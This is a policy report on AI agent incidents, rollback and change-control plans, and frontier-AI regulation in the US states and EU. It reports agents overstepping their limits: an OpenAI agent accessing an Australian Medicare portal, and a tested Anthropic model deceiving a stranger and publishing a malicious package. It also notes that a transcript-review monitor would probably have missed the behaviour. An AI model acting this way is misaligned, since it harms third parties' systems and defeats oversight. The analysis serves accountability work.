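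The government heard nothing for 84 days. For about eight weeks, OpenAI itself had not noticed the access. It then waited almost four more weeks because, it said, it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed report. OpenAI later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first notice, which EU law allows when a company does not yet know the cause, would have let the government check and protect its systems in August. Once notified, the government took 12 more days to ask for details. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra.

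The known effects are limited but not fully settled. The government told Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, that the agent read both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached the records of individual patients or clients. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent reached four government systems, whereas Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, describes the three others as "potentially compromised". To resolve this, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's transcript of the agent's actions with the government's logs of what its servers sent.

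Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations, and told OpenAI's Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Bot Mutiny also cites a TechCrunch report that Australia would investigate whether the access broke the law.

The cause is less clear than in the British case. A July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review earlier training and evaluation activity, and the review uncovered the access. EconoTimes describes the agent's model as a research model, which outsiders may be unable to run, and does not identify the snapshot. Only OpenAI could therefore test which instruction, tool or round of training made the agent enter the portal.

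### Undoing what an agent did

Returning to an earlier model affects what agents do next but does not undo what they have already done. Each kind of completed action needs its own remedy.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or changed a file | Restore a backup | Loss of work done since the backup |
| Submitted code to a project | The maintainer rejects or removes it | Copies in other projects, if someone accepted it |
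| Published a software package | The host removes it | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Created accounts and sent messages | The service deletes them | The effect on people who read them |
| Read or disclosed private data | Delete known copies and warn those affected | Copies and knowledge that nobody can recall |

In one of Anthropic's own incidents, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package from Mythos 5, according to Forkast. Removing the package from the public index could not clean those systems, so someone had to find their owners. AISI had a smaller task after its July test, when it worked with GitHub to delete the agent's traces and notify the users the agent had contacted.

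Deleting such traces can also destroy evidence. AISI's transcripts should contain the text of the agent's messages, but they cannot show how many strangers read those messages. Before removing anything, the operator should ask the service to save a copy and the access records.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent's software should be built to let people check the results of an action afterwards and undo it, because checking every step in advance is slow and difficult. For example, a database can hold a change open until a person confirms it, and a file store can keep the previous version. For actions that cannot be reversed, the software limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

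Undoing an agent's actions suits an agent that works on its owner's files. It would have helped much less in the two cases from 2026, because the operators could not undo actions on GitHub or an Australian government server. It also depends on someone noticing the problem in time, and OpenAI took eight weeks. Restricting access beforehand protects other people's systems better. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

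### What an agent's incident record should contain

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. The July attack has possible causes in each. The system contributed through its training and missing filters, and the context through the faulty instructions and access to the open internet. The third group covers errors in the agent's reasoning, such as treating a real person as simulated. An investigator with only the model's version number could examine the first group at most.

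The British replays depended on the summaries the model writes of its own earlier work, which an ordinary log might omit. Once an agent continues from a summary, that text is its memory of the task, so a mistake in it can influence every later step. The record should also state which filters were on and what network access the agent had at the time.

To clean up, the operator needs a list of everything the agent created or changed outside its own machine, with the address and time of each item. A copy of what was there before each change would make restoration easier. If the agent only read data, the record should identify the files so that their owner can judge what was exposed and whom to warn.

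Investigators should record the agent's own explanations but not treat them as findings. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the software Anthropic used to review transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. A list of the outside systems the agent contacted would be harder to misread.

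### Who may be responsible

The July attack would not have happened without internet access, and it probably would not have happened with a model like Opus 5.5. The decisions of both AISI and Anthropic therefore count as causes under the counterfactual test, but the test does not show how to divide responsibility between them. The incidents have raised unresolved questions about liability, according to The Record.

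Anthropic developed and trained the model, which deceived a stranger to finish a task. AISI tested and operated it, chose its permissions, switched off the filters and wrote the faulty instructions. AISI has admitted that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier observes that the agent went beyond its assignment without breaking an explicit prohibition. The lack of a prohibition supports assigning more of the responsibility to AISI, though the replays suggest that one would not always have stopped the agent.

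UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). This rule is sensible for testers, who are trying to find out how a model misbehaves. The developer is still responsible for how the model behaves, because most customers cannot build such an environment and will rely on the model's training.

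Anthropic's own incidents also involved a supplier, an outside company that had built the test environment. A misconfiguration connected the environment to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no access. Forkast reports that Anthropic at first called one of these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as intended. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated. This bias helps explain why the model, having reached real systems through the supplier's mistake, carried on despite signs that they were real.

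Developers may also have a duty to warn. Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days before the British agents began to misbehave, and published its reasons on 30 July. If AISI did not know those reasons, an earlier private warning might have led it to restrict internet access in time.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI both developed and operated the agent, so no customer or outside tester shares the blame. The Australian government was responsible for the security of its portal and for an inbox that staff checked once a day. Those weaknesses may have made the breach easier and the response slower, but they did not give OpenAI's agent permission to enter.

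## Whether pre-approved change plans can work for general-purpose AI

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Cursor changed their products without a regulator's permission, and each company decided for itself what to test and record. A medical manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must agree on its tests with the FDA in advance. Developers of chatbots and agents could write similar plans, though they would be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a medical device.

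### The case for copying the medical method

Pre-approved change plans would have helped in several of the chatbot cases. If xAI's release software had accepted only changes on an approved list, one employee could not have rewritten Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. In August 2026, simulated conversations about self-harm and trials with real users gave OpenAI conflicting results. If the company had decided in advance which should take precedence, nobody would have to wonder whether it had picked the more convenient result.

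With a record of versions, investigators would have known which model produced Grok's sexualised images of minors. A company with a rollback plan chooses its fallback before an emergency begins.

*From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) gives a more general reason for continuing oversight, which is that an adaptive medical system may later produce outputs the regulator did not expect when approving it. Solaiman therefore proposes governing such systems during research, at approval and in use. The argument concerns only health care, but chatbots change at least as often as these medical systems.

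The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies similar ideas to the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who sign it set limits on acceptable risk in advance, decide when they will run further tests, and keep a dated log of changes to their risk reports. The chapter also asks them to keep records before anything goes wrong, because evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. This supports much of the case for the medical method, but under the Code no regulator approves specific changes in advance.

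### The case against

In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues welcome change plans for medical AI but see an "inherent conflict" between systems meant to evolve in use and rules designed for devices. They add that manufacturers in countries such as the US have found that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator allows. Their examples all have a medical purpose. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because it has no single purpose.

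The FDA's patient monitor has one job and two main measures. People use a chatbot for homework, code, legal letters and questions about drugs, and an update can improve one use while damaging another. Suppose a plan covers 50 uses, with a separate non-inferiority test for each, and an equally good new version passes any one test 95% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all 50 with a probability of

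0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

so the plan would block 92% of harmless updates. To let 95% of them through, the developer would have to raise the pass rate of each test to about 99.9%, which takes roughly twice as many test cases per use. In total it would need about 100 times as many cases as for a single use, and it would still have no test for the 51st.

A plan also cannot set a pass mark for an ability that its writers did not anticipate. When the monitor's new model turned out to predict instability, the manufacturer could notice because the device did little else. An update meant to improve a language model's programming could also make it much better at writing malicious software, and the planned tests might miss this because they only cover programming.

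Updates can also come too quickly for anyone to review, as with Cursor's several new versions a day. And many companies alter the same model. A developer could follow its own plan exactly and still contribute to an injury because a customer had shortened the prompt, as the hospital did in the example of the missed blood clot.

Medical manufacturers prepare a PCCP because without one they may wait months for permission to change a product. Chatbot developers usually need no permission, so they would gain little from the work of preparing a plan unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required one.

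These objections are strong against one plan for everything a model can do, but much weaker against a plan for a single product built on it, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. The shop can list its assistant's intended tasks and test it on them with the shop's own prompt and tools. For the underlying model, the developer can still set pass marks on tests for known dangers, keep snapshots and prepare a rollback. But regulators should not treat a pass on those tests as evidence about the model's other uses.

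### When a changed model triggers duties under present rules

Three US states and the EU have rules for developers of the most powerful models, but none provides for approving changes in advance. The state laws cover "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later training by the developer counts towards this total, so a model can cross the threshold through updates.

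California's SB 53 is the oldest of the state laws, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to follow California's closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

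| Rules | Start | Which changes count | What the developer must do | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Those that make a version "substantially modified" | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | 72 hours |
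| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Those that materially undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable | Reassess the risks and update its report to the EU's AI Office before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of the state laws defines "substantially modified". California and New York instead require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a change is big enough to count as substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish their criteria.

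The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. The law does not list tests that developers must repeat. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer whose framework required no new tests after a small update would have no new assessment to summarise.

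Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties on frameworks and audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The duty to report on modified versions has no such delay in the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. Large developers would therefore have to report substantial modifications in 2027, before Illinois required them to say which modifications count as substantial. Most will already have a framework for California, so this gap may matter little. The audits could matter more, because an outsider will check whether a company complies with the law's rules on its framework and reports.

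In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) avoids having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one by treating all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance by signing the Code or by other means, and the Commission can enforce the rules, including through recalls, from August 2026.

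A signatory must complete a full reassessment before it releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier justification. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still hold. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, many automated, at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of further training. For its most capable models, it must also update its report at least every six months unless an exception applies. This limits how long small changes can accumulate, although a model retrained every five hours would go through almost 900 versions in six months.

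One exception covers a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos gives the example of a company that trains three related models at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, the smaller one needs little extra work. This is sensible for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but it would be a poor way to check for flattery, which a smaller model could easily show more of.

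Another weakness of the Code is that it depends on the developer having reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI might have decided in good faith that no full reassessment was necessary. The lighter tests would have helped only if one of them had measured flattery. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, relies on foresight even more directly. It would lift some requirements if the developer did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

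### Changes to prompts and tools alone

In the three states, a change to the prompt or tools alone would count only if the developer's own criteria included it. The Code is clearer about tools. The European Commission lists "access to additional tools" among its examples of changes that may require a new assessment. A new prompt is not on that list, but it could count if it materially changed how the model tended to behave. To count, either change must also weaken the argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, so most edits to a chatbot's tone would not qualify.

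The developer's report to the AI Office must include the system prompt, so after an incident the Office could compare the prompt in use with the one in the latest report. But the reported prompt might be months old, and the developer might have edited it several times since.

Companies that build on someone else's model mostly fall outside these rules. New York's law does not treat a company that only uses, hosts or builds on another's model as a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, a company that modifies a model can take on the developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, according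 to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission expects most modifications to stay below this level, according to its *General FAQ*.

Editing a prompt involves no training, so the pharmacy chain could rewrite its chatbot's instructions every day without triggering a duty under any of the four sets of rules. Other laws on safety, consumer protection or liability might still apply.

### Which incidents developers must report

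The state deadlines are short but apply to few events. A "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

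A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler and the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal probably all fall outside this definition.

If a qualifying incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other qualifying incidents, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the developer 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The signed Illinois law kept the same 72-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

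The Code uses the same reporting deadlines as Article 73 of the AI Act, which range from two to fifteen days, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Medicare breach had happened in the EU and counted as serious, a signatory would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved, whereas OpenAI took almost four weeks.

A developer may know little about an incident if another company has altered its model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law, she wrote in a memo that a developer in this position could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but the company that altered the model may have no duty to supply the missing facts.

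### Retesting under developers' own safety frameworks

The state laws let developers set the threshold, so the wording of developers' frameworks matters. Companies have revised them several times, but two earlier versions show the main kinds of trigger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one the company had fully assessed, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The policy defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency.

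Because each new model was compared with the last fully assessed one, small changes added up. If each update raised effective compute by 10%, the fifteenth would pass the threshold (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2). The FDA's comparison with the original device works similarly. However, a company that released weekly updates could still make about 26 before the six-month limit required a full assessment.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered every new frontier model the company planned to release. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as major new features, if they made earlier safety reports inapplicable. A small update was covered if it brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. To apply this rule, OpenAI had to measure abilities after small updates too.

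Both frameworks concentrated on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An update could make a chatbot worse at answering questions about warfarin, or more likely to flatter users, while staying far below either company's thresholds. Fully assessing every small update would be wasteful, but a developer could run a short, fixed set of tests on every update, including prompt changes, and compare the results with an old version's. Anthropic has promised something close to this for Claude Code.

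### Proposals for responding to incidents

In 2023 O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a framework for "deployment corrections", the actions a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a feature, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. This range is useful because a developer that can only leave a model running or shut it down may wait too long to act.

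The framework's four stages are preparation, monitoring, correction and recovery. O'Brien, Ee and Williams advised developers to set up dedicated teams, keep control over access to their models, and agree with business customers beforehand that such corrections may happen.

Later work, such as the 2025 list of records by Ezell and colleagues, has mostly been about evidence and reporting. The Code, published in the same year, adds a reporting schedule. The first report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the developer's response. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis that covers the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

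Asking developers for the root cause later is good because they then have no reason to delay a warning until they finish investigating. The Code also requires them to keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten. But it does not expressly require them to keep the weights, so a company could have a detailed description of a model that it can no longer run.

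The state laws of 2025 and 2026 add yearly public summaries of reported incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will be anonymised, which may encourage frank reporting but may also leave business customers unable to tell whether an incident involved the model they use.

### When a rollback is not enough

A rollback brings back the old version's faults, as happened with GPT-4o. These may include a security hole that the update closed, which attackers may have learned about from the announcement of the fix. Developers should therefore test stored fallback versions against current attacks. Sometimes it will be safer to keep the new version and switch off the harmful feature.

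Customers may also have come to depend on the new version. Suppose a travel agency's booking program reads 03/04 as 3 April because the new model writes dates that way. If the developer restores the old model overnight, and it writes 03/04 for 4 March, the agency will book the wrong flights. The developer could offer both versions and let customers move when they are ready, as many developers do with models labelled by release date. But some customers would then stay on the faulty version for months.

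Developers cannot change or delete model weights that people have already downloaded. O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded models with downloadable weights from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The Commission could order a recall, which would stop companies from offering the model in the EU but would not delete the copies on people's computers. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one. Most responsible users will probably switch, but someone who uses the fault to get around a safeguard has no reason to.

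Testing before publication matters more for open-weight models. A developer could also offer the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, it could still withdraw a version whose faults appeared only in use.

### An illustrative plan for a customer-service assistant

The following plan is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. An online furniture shop has an assistant that answers questions about orders and returns and can pay refunds of up to €50. It handles 20,000 conversations a day. The shop rents the model from a developer that offers versions labelled by date.

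| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New wording in the system prompt, or a newer version of the same developer's model |
| Tests | 2,000 past questions with agreed answers, and 1,000 attempts to obtain an unjustified refund |
| Pass marks | The 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of 2 percentage points or more in correct answers, against both the current and the original version; no unjustified refunds |
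| Staged rollout | A random 5% of conversations until 3,000 are complete, then 25% until another 15,000 are complete, then all |
| Stop rule | Return to the fallback if staff have to correct 80 of the 3,000 conversations or 345 of the 15,000, or after any refund above €50 or disclosure of another customer's data |
| Fallback | The last version to complete a rollout, which the shop retests every month; human staff if that version is unavailable |
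| Records | The version of each part, the full text sent to the model and all tool results for each conversation, for one year; every configuration and test result, for five years |
| Decision-maker | Marta Lind, head of customer service; any supervisor may stop a rollout, but only Lind may restart it |

Staff normally correct 2% of conversations, or about 60 in 3,000. The rollout stops if corrections reach 80, and the chance of that is below 1% if the new version is no worse. If the true rate rises to 3%, the rule stops the rollout about 87% of the time. The count can only go up, so supervisors can check it every hour without adding false alarms.

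A strike by delivery drivers might also produce 80 corrections. The rollout would stop anyway, and Lind would then check the correction rate in the 95% of conversations still handled by the old version. If it had risen just as much, the strike would be the likely cause and she could restart the rollout.

Even if the refund test shows no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The shop can accept this because each mistake costs at most €50.

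The plan also depends on the developer, so the contract should require the developer to keep the fallback model available and announce any changes to it. An unannounced change would reach all the shop's customers at once. No regulator approves the plan, but the shop's insurer could review it and keep a dated copy, so that the shop could not quietly relax a pass mark after seeing a bad result.

In March the developer releases a newer model, which is a permitted change. The current version answers 1,900 of the 2,000 questions correctly and the new one 1,888. On 100 questions, one version is right and the other wrong, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.6. The original version answered 1,904 correctly. If the new version differs from it on 100 questions too, the loss since the original could be as high as 1.8 points, which is still within the margin.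 The new model grants no unjustified refunds. Staff correct 71 of the first 3,000 conversations (2.4%) and 310 of the next 15,000 (2.1%), so the shop gives the new version to everyone.

In April the shop wants to let the assistant change delivery addresses. This change falls outside the plan, even though it would add only one sentence to the prompt and the model might handle the task well. A thief could pose as a customer and redirect a €2,000 sofa. None of the 3,000 test cases involves an address change, and the stop rule would trigger too late, because the real customer would complain only when the sofa failed to arrive. The shop needs a new plan that tests the assistant against impostors and counts misdirected parcels. It should also delay each address change by a few hours and notify the customer at the old contact details, so the customer can cancel it.
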